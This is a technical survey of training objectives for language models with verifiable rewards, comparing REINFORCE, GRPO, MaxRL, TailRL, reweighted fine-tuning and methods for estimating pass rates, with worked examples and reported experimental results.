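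Problems with equal weights can still affect the gradient unequally, because ∇Z shrinks when successes are rare. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, isolate this effect by writing ∇Z as Z(1−Z) times the difference between the average step towards a correct output and the average step towards a wrong one. REINFORCE multiplies that difference by 0.16 on Problem A and 0.09 on Problem B, GRPO by 0.40 and 0.30, and log Z by 0.20 and 0.90. If the differences are about the same size on both problems, the easy problem contributes more to the gradient under REINFORCE and GRPO, and the hard one contributes more only under log Z.

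Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain Z. The functions all have the same maximum on a single problem, and a flexible enough model would reach it on every problem at once by always passing. Davis and Recht compare choosing a function to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, which usually lead to similar results. But they acknowledge that the function may affect the course of training, which usually stops long before the model passes every time.

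### Two ways to average over successes

Averaging over successes leads to log Z for a simple reason. The pass rate is Z = Σ_y p_θ(y|x)V(x,y), and the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

∇Z = Σ_y p_θ(y|x) V(x,y) ∇log p_θ(y|x)

Statisticians call ∇log p_θ(y|x) the score of y. It is the direction that makes y more likely. Dividing both sides by Z gives

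∇log Z = Σ_y [ p_θ(y|x) V(x,y) / Z ] ∇log p_θ(y|x)

The bracketed term is the current model's distribution conditioned on success, so the gradient of log Z is the average of the log-probability gradient over the model's successful outputs.

Russo proves that the first step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning points in the REINFORCE direction, not along the gradient of log Z, although both average scores over successful outputs. The averages differ because ordinary supervised training pools the successes from all problems, whereas the gradient of log Z averages over the successes of each problem and then over problems.

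In the pool, problem x has share q(x)Z(x)/Z̄, where q(x) is its share of the draws and Z̄ is the overall acceptance rate. The first step is therefore

Σ_x [ q(x)Z(x)/Z̄ ] ∇Z(x)/Z(x) = (1/Z̄) Σ_x q(x) ∇Z(x)

which is the REINFORCE gradient divided by the overall acceptance rate. The extra samples from easy problems exactly cancel the factor 1/Z. In the two-problem example, Problem A makes up 89% of the pool and its weight under log Z is 1.25, while Problem B makes up 11% and its weight is 10. Both products are 1.11.

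If a developer gives every problem the same total weight, for instance with equal quotas, training initially follows the gradient of log Z instead. Quotas proportional to fail rate shift even more weight to hard problems, and would start with weights of 0.25 and 9 on the two problems.

All of this holds only at the first step, because supervised training then continues on the same samples. Russo therefore describes REINFORCE as success conditioning that draws new samples at each step. The supervised version takes many steps per sample, which helps when generating and checking outputs takes more resources than training on them.

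### MaxRL: dividing by the number of successes

Sampling until a success appears can take many draws on a hard problem. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, keep the number of samples per problem fixed at N and change only the normalisation. With g_i for the score of sample i, V_i for its verdict and K for the number of samples that pass, the two estimates are

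REINFORCE: (1/N) Σ_i V_i g_i

MaxRL: (1/K) Σ_i V_i g_i, or zero if K = 0

Because K is usually larger on easy problems, dividing by it changes the expected gradient as well as its size. To find the new expectation, suppose first that at least one sample passes. The accepted samples are then independent draws from the success-conditioned distribution, so their average score has expectation ∇log Z, or ∇Z/Z. At least one sample passes with probability 1 − (1−Z)^N, and otherwise the estimate is zero. The expectation is therefore

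[ 1 − (1−Z)^N ] / Z · ∇Z = Σ_{k=1}^{N} (1−Z)^{k−1} ∇Z

where the right-hand side is the usual expansion of a geometric sum. Since pass@k is 1 − (1−Z)^k, its gradient is k(1−Z)^{k−1}∇Z, and the sum becomes

∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + … + (1/N)∇pass@N

The full expansion of log Z is −Σ_k (1−Z)^k/k. REINFORCE estimates only the first term, and using more samples makes that estimate less noisy without changing the objective. In MaxRL, each extra sample also adds a term to the objective, which approaches log Z as the number of samples grows.

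With N = 8, the weights are 1.25 on Problem A and 5.7 on Problem B. With N = 32, the weight on Problem B is 9.7, close to its limit of 10. The weight cannot exceed N, so with eight samples a problem with a pass rate of 0.005 gets a weight of 7.9, compared with 200 under log Z.

Davis and Recht had already analysed this estimator as a form of rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws, and their formula implies the same weights. Tajwar and colleagues added the connection to pass@k, a way to reduce the noise, and experiments. The two groups also disagree about what log Z means. Tajwar and colleagues treat "the answer is correct" as an observed event, so log Z is its log-likelihood and maximum likelihood is the natural objective. Davis and Recht argue, in effect, that log Z is an ordinary likelihood only if each problem has a single correct answer. Problems with numerical answers meet this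 condition if the reasoning is treated as a hidden step. Proofs and programs meet it less well, because a problem can have many correct ones.

To reduce the noise, Tajwar and colleagues use a control variate, a quantity with a known average that fluctuates together with the estimate. Scores average to zero over a model's own samples, because the probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting the average score of all N samples therefore leaves the expectation unchanged:

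Σ_i ( V_i/K − 1/N ) g_i

Failed samples now have a coefficient of −1/N, so training makes them less likely. The algorithm they recommend has one further change, in its second step:

1. Draw N samples for the problem and count the K that pass.
2. If K = 0, skip the problem.
3. Otherwise, compute each sample's advantage, (V_i − K/N) / (K/N).
4. Multiply each score by its advantage, and average over the N samples and then over the problems in the batch.

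GRPO uses the same numerator as MaxRL but divides by the standard deviation. If one sample in eight passes, MaxRL gives it an advantage of 7 and each failure −1, while GRPO gives 2.65 and −0.38. If six of the eight pass, MaxRL gives each success 0.33 and each failure −1, while GRPO gives 0.58 and −1.73.

Skipping problems with no successes slightly changes the objective. The control variate averages to zero over all groups of samples, but over groups with at least one success it averages (1−Z)^{N−1}∇Z, which is the last term of the sum. The algorithm therefore drops that term and behaves as if it had N − 1 samples, which lowers the weight on Problem B from 5.7 to 5.2. Tajwar and colleagues accept this because skipping is simpler and performed better in their experiments.

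### Results on images, mazes and mathematics

Image classification allows a direct test, because a classifier gives the exact probability of the right label, so a developer can maximise its logarithm without sampling. Tajwar and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, where an untrained model guesses the right class about once in a thousand tries. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood. GRPO improved more slowly, and REINFORCE hardly improved. REINFORCE may have failed partly because its steps were too small. At a pass rate of 0.001, its gradient is a thousand times smaller than that of log Z, and the largest learning rate they tried was only ten times the one they used.

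For the next experiment, they trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each attempt with the average of the others. MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. A cheaper set of runs, all with 128 attempts per maze, included more methods:

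| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| Differential smoothing | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| SELF (directs training to problems with low pass rates) | 46.1 | 87.5 |
| PKPO (maximises pass@16) | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 |

PKPO and MaxRL both optimize pass@k, but PKPO does so for a single value of k. Its weight, k(1−Z)^{k−1}, is close to zero once a problem's pass rate Z is moderately high. At k = 16, PKPO gives Problem A a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰, while MaxRL gives it 1.25.

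With little data, MaxRL was slower at first. Tajwar and colleagues trained the small language model SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for up to 50 passes over GSM8K. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes, and their pass@k then fell far below the base model's. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. Its pass@k was above the base model's for much of the run.

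The largest experiment used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 attempts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. The paper's headline claim of up to 20 times better test-time scaling comes from these runs, in which GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to match MaxRL's results.

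That saving assumes a perfect verifier at run time to pick out the correct sample. Without one, users would benefit mainly from the smaller gain in pass@1.

Because w applies to whole problems, it changes the length of the expected gradient on any one problem but not its direction. On Problem A, MaxRL therefore favours the standard solution over the unusual one, just as REINFORCE does. MaxRL probably preserves pass@k by changing the balance between problems. Tajwar and colleagues found that GRPO and RLOO pushed the pass rates of individual problems towards 0 or 1, whereas MaxRL kept them spread out and found at least one correct solution for more of the training problems. They also suspect that GRPO puts too much effort into easy problems. At a pass rate of 0.99, GRPO's weight is 10, the same as at 0.01, while log Z's is 1.01.

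### When the choice of weight matters

Heckel and colleagues tested several weights that favour hard problems and found that the benefit depends on the starting point. One of them, Linear-R, has the same advantages as MaxRL, except that it gives every sample an advantage of −1 when a problem has no successes, whereas MaxRL skips the problem.

In the first experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B started at 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. After 150 to 200 training steps, all methods had reached about 74%. RLOO and GRPO then stalled, while the weights that favour hard problems raised accuracy to about 80%. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar results. These weights also beat GRPO on GSM8K, though by less, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model that started at 1.3%.

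The advantage disappeared for models that were already good at the task. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 38% to between 53% and 56% on MATH with every weight tested, and a model already trained on reasoning traces showed no difference either. By step 90, hardly any MATH problems had a pass rate just above zero, so the extra weight had few problems to act on. A developer can check for this in advance by plotting the distribution of K/N over the training problems. If few problems have only one or two successes, changing the weight is unlikely to help.

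The same paper gives a theoretical justification for GRPO's weight, which Davis and Recht could not find. In a simplified model of training on one problem, the pass rate Z grows at a speed proportional to Z(1−Z)w(Z). The time to move between two pass rates is then the integral of 1/(Z(1−Z)w). If the integral of w over the same range is fixed, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this time is shortest when w is proportional to 1/√(Z(1−Z)), which is GRPO's weight. But this measures time in updates. When successes are rare, an update that contains one takes about 1/Z samples, and accounting for those samples changes the best weight to 1/(Z√(1−Z)). This weight is 2.8 on Problem A and 10.5 on Problem B. The result depends on holding the total weight fixed, which is a convention for comparing algorithms and not a limit that training imposes.

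In Heckel and colleagues' tests on the arithmetic puzzles, averaging over the successes alone, without the control variate, did much worse than every other method they tried. This method has the same 1/Z weight in the limit, so the noise in the estimate evidently matters as much as the objective.

They also found that skipping groups with no successes made training less stable and less accurate, at least for one of their weights, which contradicts the experience of Tajwar and colleagues. Such groups carry some information because the average score of a failed sample is −∇Z/(1−Z), so making failures less likely raises the pass rate on average, even before the model finds a success. But early in the GSM8K runs, most problems had no successes and these groups dominated the gradient, so Heckel and colleagues ignored them for the first 50 or 100 steps. Whether to include them probably depends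 on how many there are.

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) reports a less favourable result for weights of this kind. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write both program specifications and verified programs that meet them, using the same advantages as MaxRL. Yang chose to divide by the mean, as MaxRL does, for its theoretical properties. In early runs, Yang saw no large or consistent difference between this normalisation and GRPO's, but those runs were not a controlled comparison.

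### Extending the weights to scores

MaxRL needs a verdict of 0 or 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to scores between 0 and 1 by treating every possible threshold as a pass mark. The new objective, TailRL, is the average over all thresholds τ of the log-probability that a sample scores above τ. A threshold that samples rarely exceed gets a large weight, as a hard problem does in MaxRL.

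To estimate the gradient, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that score above it. Suppose three samples score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, so each gets 0.2/3, or 0.067. The top two share the next 0.3, which brings the middle sample to 0.217. Only the best sample gets the last 0.4, which brings it to 0.617. Plain REINFORCE would give weights of 0.067, 0.167 and 0.3. When scores are either 0 or 1, each of the K accepted samples gets 1/K, and TailRL becomes MaxRL. TailRL's gradient is a sum like MaxRL's, with the expected best score among k samples in place of pass@k.

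Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the speedup if the rewrite was correct and zero if it wasn't, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original. More than 98% of their attempts were correct, but their average reward was just below 1. The model trained with TailRL made more mistakes, but its average reward was 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts at each held-out program ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average. GRPO and RLOO therefore did worse even on average reward, which they are meant to maximise. Once almost every attempt is a copy, the model no longer samples the faster programs it could learn from.

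The maze experiments used starting models whose chance of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1% down to 0.01%. GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest starting models but came close to TailRL from the stronger ones, which is consistent with Heckel and colleagues' findings. On a task that required clicking the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed eight attempts to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024.

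### Noise, bad verdicts and problems without successes

A large weight on rare successes makes the gradient depend on very few samples. With eight draws on Problem B, two-thirds of the groups that contain a success contain exactly one, and that sample provides the whole positive part of the problem's gradient. Yang warns that when most groups contain no success, the optimiser's momentum can carry such an update through many later steps that have no signal to correct it. Tajwar and colleagues found that maze runs with four attempts per problem could collapse when the batch was small, so they used batches of 256 problems. They also found that MaxRL's gradient became more stable with more attempts. A developer who can draw only a few samples per problem should therefore use large batches, and should tune the learning rate separately for each weight, since the weights also change the size of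 the gradient.

The verifier's mistakes on hard problems also get more weight. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs, a problem that the model never truly solves gets a weight of 6.7 with eight samples, more than five times that of Problem A. If an audit finds many false positives among problems with low pass rates, REINFORCE or GRPO is safer until the developer improves the verifier.

When the model never succeeds, ∇Z is zero, so no choice of w helps. A problem with a pass rate of 0.005 has no success in 16 samples 92% of the time, so MaxRL skips it in most batches. Drawing more samples helps if the pass rate is low but not zero. Davis and Recht point out that if it is zero, no policy-gradient method can make progress until the developer finds a correct answer some other way.

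## Using rejected outputs and outputs from older models

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards every output that fails, which on Problem B is nine-tenths of them. It also keeps training on the accepted outputs after the model has diverged from the version that generated them. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems, but it needs new samples after every update. Several methods are designed to get some of the same benefit from samples the developer already has.

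### Steps that only look useful

An accepted solution can contain steps that did nothing to make it right. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem pass, and two steps, U and S, each appear in 40% of the accepted ones. U appears in 5% of the rejected solutions and S in 60%. Solutions containing U then pass 89% of the time and solutions containing S pass 40% of the time, which is below the overall rate of 50%. Nobody could tell which step helps from the accepted solutions alone, because both steps are equally common in them.

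Matching p+ would help somewhat here, since S would fall from 50% of solutions to 40% and U would rise from 22.5% to 40%. But the model would still write S often, and on a new problem it might not recover.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied what such steps do to training. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then drew 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned models, kept up to four different solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the pretrained DeepSeek-Math-7B on those.

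At first, training on self-generated solutions worked better than training on solutions from stronger models, and helped as much as doubling the number of problems and solutions from those models. Even when both datasets had one solution per problem, the self-generated solutions gave results more than 1% better, apparently because they were already more likely under the pretrained model, which could fit them without memorising.

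Setlur and colleagues kept the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of solutions written by the model itself from 10,000 to 50,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They attributed this to faulty steps that checking only the final answer doesn't catch. For example, one accepted solution calculates how much more money a girl needs for a $100 wallet. It doubles the price midway and gives $200 as the amount she needs, then drops that figure and reaches the correct answer, $5.

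To test this explanation, they deliberately made the problem worse. They collected steps from which the fine-tuned model usually went on to a wrong answer, and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that had supplied the samples, and it often wrote more steps of this kind. So these steps can do harm, although the amount inserted was artificial and the experiment doesn't show how much of the original plateau they caused. The result is compatible with Russo's guarantee that conditioning on success never hurts, because solutions with inserted steps are not samples from p+, and the harm appeared on new problems.

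### A value for each step

To find out whether a step helped, a developer can restart the model just after the step and count how often the continuations succeed. This estimates h, the chance of success from a partial solution. The change in h across a step is the step's advantage. Setlur and colleagues used the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds, which can be estimated with less noise when it is close to 1. If a step lowers h from 0.5 to 0.1, this chance falls from 0.97 to 0.41.

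Their main method works as follows:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. Estimate the chance of success after every step.
3. Find the first step at which it reaches its lowest value, and cut the solution off there.
4. Pair this fragment, y−, with a correct solution, y+.
5. Train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO maximises

log σ( β log[p_θ(y+)/p_ref(y+)] − β log[p_θ(y−)/p_ref(y−)] )

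where σ is the logistic function, p_ref is the model before this stage and β sets how strongly training holds the new model to it. The objective rises when y+ gains probability relative to y−.

This method did as well as supervised training on eight times as many synthetic examples. The gain in accuracy is smaller than "eightfold" suggests, because the error rate fell slowly as data increased. The fitted error rate was proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples, so eight times the data would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The comparison also leaves out the large amount of sampling the method needs for the continuations.

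Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones brought no improvement over the supervised model. Such pairs penalise the good steps in a wrong solution and reward the bad steps in a right one. The step-level version also undid damage in the model that had learned the inserted steps, raising its accuracy by more than 6%. Adding low-value steps from correct solutions to the pairs further reduced the error on MATH at every dataset size.

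The estimates are useful only while the model still fails after a bad step. If it has learned to recover on the training problems, the continuations succeed and the step looks harmless. On a path-finding puzzle, the method worked from checkpoints at 60 and 200 training iterations but had no effect at 580, by which point the model had memorised the training data. A developer who wants step values should therefore estimate them before training for many epochs.

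Slinko et al. and Mang et al. later got gains from judging the steps as well as the outcome, which supports the same conclusion. But failures can also help without step values, if they are handled carefully in the loss.

### Why pushing probability down can go wrong

Suppose a developer gives accepted outputs a reward of 1 and rejected ones −1, and trains repeatedly on one batch of base-model samples. On average, training maximises

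Σ_accepted p0(y|x) log p_θ(y|x) − Σ_rejected p0(y|x) log p_θ(y|x)

The first sum has a maximum, but the second part can grow without limit as the model drives a rejected output's probability towards zero. On Problem A, moving from the base model to p+ raises the first sum by 0.18. Cutting the wrong answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the second part by 1.38, although it hardly changes the pass rate. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of outputs that are already too rare to matter, and this makes the parameters worse. The problem hardly arises with fresh samples, because the model rarely produces an output that it has already made very unlikely.

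*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* fixes this by giving each rejected output a weight of

min( p_θ(y|x) / p0(y|x), 1 )

Once the probability of the wrong answer to Problem A has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, the answer has a weight of 0.1, and training lowers its probability less strongly as that probability approaches zero. Accepted outputs keep a weight of 1 even if they have become rare, so the model can still learn to produce them often again.

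The experiments trained Llama 3 8B in a single pass over the data, with 16 samples per problem on GSM8K and 32 on MATH. Without the taper, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then collapsed, and by the end most solutions did not state an answer in the required form. The tapered version kept improving, and on MATH it nearly doubled the base model's accuracy. Training on accepted samples alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy.

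The balance between successes and failures mattered a good deal. Subtracting a baseline c from the rewards gives each success a weight of 1 − c and each failure a weight of 1 + c. If half the dataset is successes, setting c = 0.7 reduces their effective share to 15%. Accuracy was best at an effective share of 10–20%, whether the dataset itself contained 10% or 50% successes, and it fell markedly above 50%. The usual advice is to set the baseline to the average reward, which would not generally give this balance.

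These results are in tension with Setlur and colleagues' failed attempt to use whole wrong solutions. The models and losses differ, and DPO's objective can rise even when the correct solution becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one's likelihood falls further. A model can evidently learn something from whole wrong solutions, even though some of their steps are correct.

With fresh samples, a model can in principle be trained on failures alone. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives the same expected gradient as 0 for success and −1 for failure. The individual updates differ. On Problem A, rewarding a sampled standard solution raises its score and lowers the unusual solution's score. Penalising a wrong answer raises both scores, but raises the standard solution's score three times as much. Failure-only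 training therefore doesn't depend on which correct solution the model sampled.

The equivalence does not hold for old samples, and the model needs some successes to learn which outputs should become more likely. In the tapered experiments, accuracy dropped when the effective share of successes became too small.

### How old samples bound the pass rate

Even a developer who uses only successes has to decide what to do with old samples as training moves the model away from p0. One argument for reweighting them starts from how maximum likelihood training affects the pass rate.

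Let u = p_θ(y|x)/p0(y|x), the factor by which an output has become more likely. The trained model's pass rate Z_θ equals the average of uV over base-model samples, or exceeds it if the trained model can write accepted outputs that the base model never would. The curve log u lies below its tangent at u = 1, so u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Therefore

Z_θ ≥ E_p0[ V(1 + log u) ] = Z(1 + r)

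where r is the average rise in the log-probability of accepted samples, as before. Maximum likelihood on those samples maximises r, and so maximises a lower bound on the pass rate. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use this connection to explain why filtered training works as well as it does.

The bound loosens as u moves away from 1. At p+, it guarantees a pass rate of 0.98 on Problem A but only 0.33 on Problem B, where accepted outputs have become ten times as likely. The true pass rate is 1 in both cases.

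This looseness is harmless by itself, because the stronger bound Z·e^r also rises with r and reaches 1 at p+. It becomes a problem when the model can't reach p+ or the developer doesn't care whether it does. If the model always passes on Problem A but writes the standard solution 95% of the time, r is about zero and the bound stays at 0.80. Maximum likelihood then moves the model back towards the base model's mix of solutions, even though its pass rate is already perfect.

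### Reweighting the accepted samples

The same inequality holds with any other distribution in place of p0, and it is tight at the current model if that distribution is the current model. The samples still come from p0, so each needs an importance weight. Importance-weighted fine-tuning minimises

−E_p+[ w log p_θ(y|x) ],  w = p_θ(y|x)/p0(y|x)

where training treats w as a constant. With exact weights, the gradient is that of the current pass rate, divided by Z. But if each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, w is already about 145, so practical versions limit it. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* applies the ratio to single tokens and, following the original settings, keeps it between 0.2 and 1.8.

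Qin and Springenberg illustrate the effect with two gambles that the base policy chooses equally often. The better gamble supplies two-thirds of the successes, so a model given ordinary training on them chooses it about 66% of the time. Weighted training gives that gamble's successes more weight as the model comes to prefer it, until the model chooses it every time. The weights in effect repeat the conditioning without new samples. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, their model trained with weights scored 66.7%, higher than a model given ordinary training on the same curated data.

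Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose a simpler change, Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so unlikely tokens get large updates. They cancel the division by multiplying each token's loss by its current probability:

−Σ_t sg(p_t) log p_t

Here p_t is the model's probability for token t of the accepted output, and sg means training treats the factor as a constant. A token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of its usual weight, while one with probability 0.9 keeps most of it.

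The method was tested on both written solutions and a model's own accepted samples. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted 100,000 questions four times each, and about 140,000 solutions passed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.9 |
| DPO | 23.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 24.0 |
| PPO | 28.7 |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 31.9 |
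| GRPO | 32.0 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 35.4 |

A method without fresh samples beat GRPO here, but the theory explains little of the result. The derivation concerns whole outputs, yet only the token-level version of the method worked. Weighting by the probability of the whole output left the model no better than the base model. That probability is tiny, about 10⁻²³ for 500 tokens with probability 0.9 each.

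The token-level loss also has a different target, because its gradient is that of the accepted tokens' probability rather than their log probability. The average probability is highest when the model always chooses the most common accepted token, so training concentrates the model's output on fewer tokens, much as a lower sampling temperature would. Wu and colleagues evaluated every model at a temperature of 1.0, which favours a model whose output is already concentrated. Testing the ordinary fine-tuned model at a lower temperature would show how much of the advantage remains.

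Dynamic Fine-Tuning reinforces what the model already favours, which makes it harder for the model to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%.

### Anchors and limits

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, object that Dynamic Fine-Tuning has nothing to keep the model from drifting. It gives more weight to likely examples, which makes them likelier still, so training ends up using less and less of the data. They add a penalty, λ KL(p0‖p_θ) with λ = 0.05, computed on next-token distributions.

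After training on 10,000 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 33.4% on medical questions with ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 42.0% with the anchor. The anchor mattered less on mathematics, where the base model was Qwen2.5-7B. With 10,000 examples, the anchored method scored 28.8 and the unanchored method 27.8. The anchored method was slightly behind with 30,000 examples but ahead with 100,000, scoring 30.5 against 26.0.

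*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead uses PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy. In its experiments, importance-weighted fine-tuning behaved similarly during training but had lower final scores.

Independent comparisons don't agree on a winner. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, trained several models on written mathematics solutions and report these accuracies on MATH:

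| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Dynamic | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| Anchored | 60.4 | 74.3 |
| Proximal | 59.5 | 67.3 |
| GFT | 70.5 | 77.3 |

GFT reduces a token's weight only if the token's probability is below a threshold. It also compares good and bad responses to the same question, including the model's own attempts, so its lead doesn't come from the token weights alone.

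Evidence on drift is mixed too. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on general chat data. Dynamic Fine-Tuning averaged 35.3 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 43.5 and 45.1 for two methods that preserve parts of a reference model's token distribution. But in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), all three models trained with Dynamic Fine-Tuning stayed within three points of their base models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while importance-weighted fine-tuning lost between 6 and 10 points. Most of these experiments used solutions that the trained model didn't write, so they are only indirect evidence about self-training.

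*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) adjusts the weight of whole problems instead. It weights each correct sample by one minus the model's current chance of success on the problem. The starting weight would be 0.2 on Problem A and 0.9 on Problem B. This shifts training away from problems as the model learns them, without changing the mix of solutions to any one problem.

### Russo's case for leaving old samples alone

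Russo disputes that accepted samples go stale. Training on them matches REINFORCE only at the first step. After that, it keeps moving the model toward p+, which depends on the base model and the verifier and so doesn't change as the model learns. Old successes are therefore "precisely the samples defining the supervised target" and need no correction.

The disagreement is about the objective. For a model flexible enough to fit anything, the losses lead to different distributions on Problem A:

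| Loss on accepted samples | Best distribution for Problem A |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 75% standard, 25% unusual |
| Importance-weighted, with exact weights | Any mix of the two |
| Dynamic | 100% standard |

If a developer wants the model to match p+, the large gradient on unlikely tokens is useful because it keeps the unusual solution in the model. Importance weights remove this effect. If the model writes the standard solution 95% of the time, the weights are 1.58 for the standard solution and 0.25 for the unusual one. The weighted data are then also 95% standard, so training on them doesn't move the model back toward p+. If the developer instead wants the highest pass rate on one attempt, the lost variety may not matter, and maximum likelihood trains the model on solutions it doesn't need.

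Russo's view also gives the developer more freedom in collecting data, since the samples need not come from the model being trained. Russo suggests adding exploration when collecting them, as Gurung and colleagues did by sampling from several proposed approaches. A developer can also pool accepted samples from several older models, which makes the target the mixture of those models conditioned on success. The result is then guaranteed to be no worse than the original mixture, but the newest model may already be better than that mixture.

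### When successes are enough

Accepted samples are enough when the verifier checks everything the developer cares about and new samples are easy to generate. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step is valid, though some steps may be pointless. If a developer can resample, there is often little reason to extract more from an old batch. Training on successes also makes sense when the developer wants to preserve variety, or when the data come from a teacher whose failures nobody kept.

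If the verifier checks only final answers, a developer should check accepted solutions for bad steps before training on successes alone. One test is to increase the number of accepted solutions per problem while keeping the problems the same. If held-out accuracy stalls or falls, as it did for Setlur and colleagues, bad steps are a likely cause, although repetition could produce the same pattern. Sampling continuations after each step and measuring how often they succeed gives more direct evidence. For 50 accepted solutions of ten steps each, eight continuations per step take 4,000 samples. If the success rate rarely drops sharply after a step, the solutions contain few bad steps that rejected outputs could help identify.

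Failures are most useful on problems that the model usually solves, where another success adds little. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tested a dataset that kept only the first success from 64 attempts at each problem and filled the rest with randomly chosen failures. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when successes were still scarce and discarding any of them hurt training.

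## Estimating acceptance rates and recovering the unfiltered distribution

Most developers who filter a model's outputs don't need the failures afterward, but some tasks require the unfiltered distribution. Forecasting how often a coding agent will fail requires its past failure rate. A simulated student used to test a tutoring program should make mistakes, and a model trained only on correct solutions will make too few. Scientists often have to fit models to selectively collected data, such as blood tests from people who agreed to take part in a study.

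If the base model is still available, a developer can sample from it again without the filter. Recovering the unfiltered distribution is harder when only the accepted data remain, for example because someone else did the sampling and filtering.

A developer can restore the original mix of problems using only the pass rates, but recovering the rejected outputs for each problem from accepted samples requires further assumptions.

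### Estimating Z and 1/Z

If K of n samples pass, K/n is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate Z. But restoring the original mix of problems requires weighting by 1/Z, and the estimate n/K is infinite when no samples pass. With n fixed, no formula based on K is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, because the expected value of any such formula is a polynomial in Z and 1/Z is not a polynomial.

Sampling until the first success avoids this difficulty. Let N be the number of draws, including the successful one. The first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − Z it fails and the process starts again. Therefore

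E[N] = 1 + (1 − Z) E[N], which gives E[N] = 1/Z

So N is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, but its reciprocal is not an unbiased estimate of Z. Its average is

E[1/N] = Z log(1/Z) / (1 − Z)

which is 0.89 on Problem A, where Z is 0.8, and 0.26 on Problem B, where Z is 0.1. The error is large on Problem B because one run in ten succeeds immediately and gives an estimate of 1.

In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use a standard correction when choosing single tokens, and it works equally well for whole outputs. Sampling continues until there are L + 1 successes. If this takes T draws, L/(T − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the acceptance rate Z. Two successes (L = 1) are enough to remove the bias, and further successes reduce the variance. For example, if the second success on Problem B comes on draw 21,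 the estimate is 1/20, or 0.05.

A single run gives a very noisy estimate of 1/Z. On Problem B, N has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5. Averaging over r successes gives a relative error of √((1 − Z)/r), so on hard problems the error is about 30% with ten successes and about 10% with a hundred. Collecting r successes takes r/Z draws on average, or 2,000 draws for ten successes at a pass rate of 0.005.

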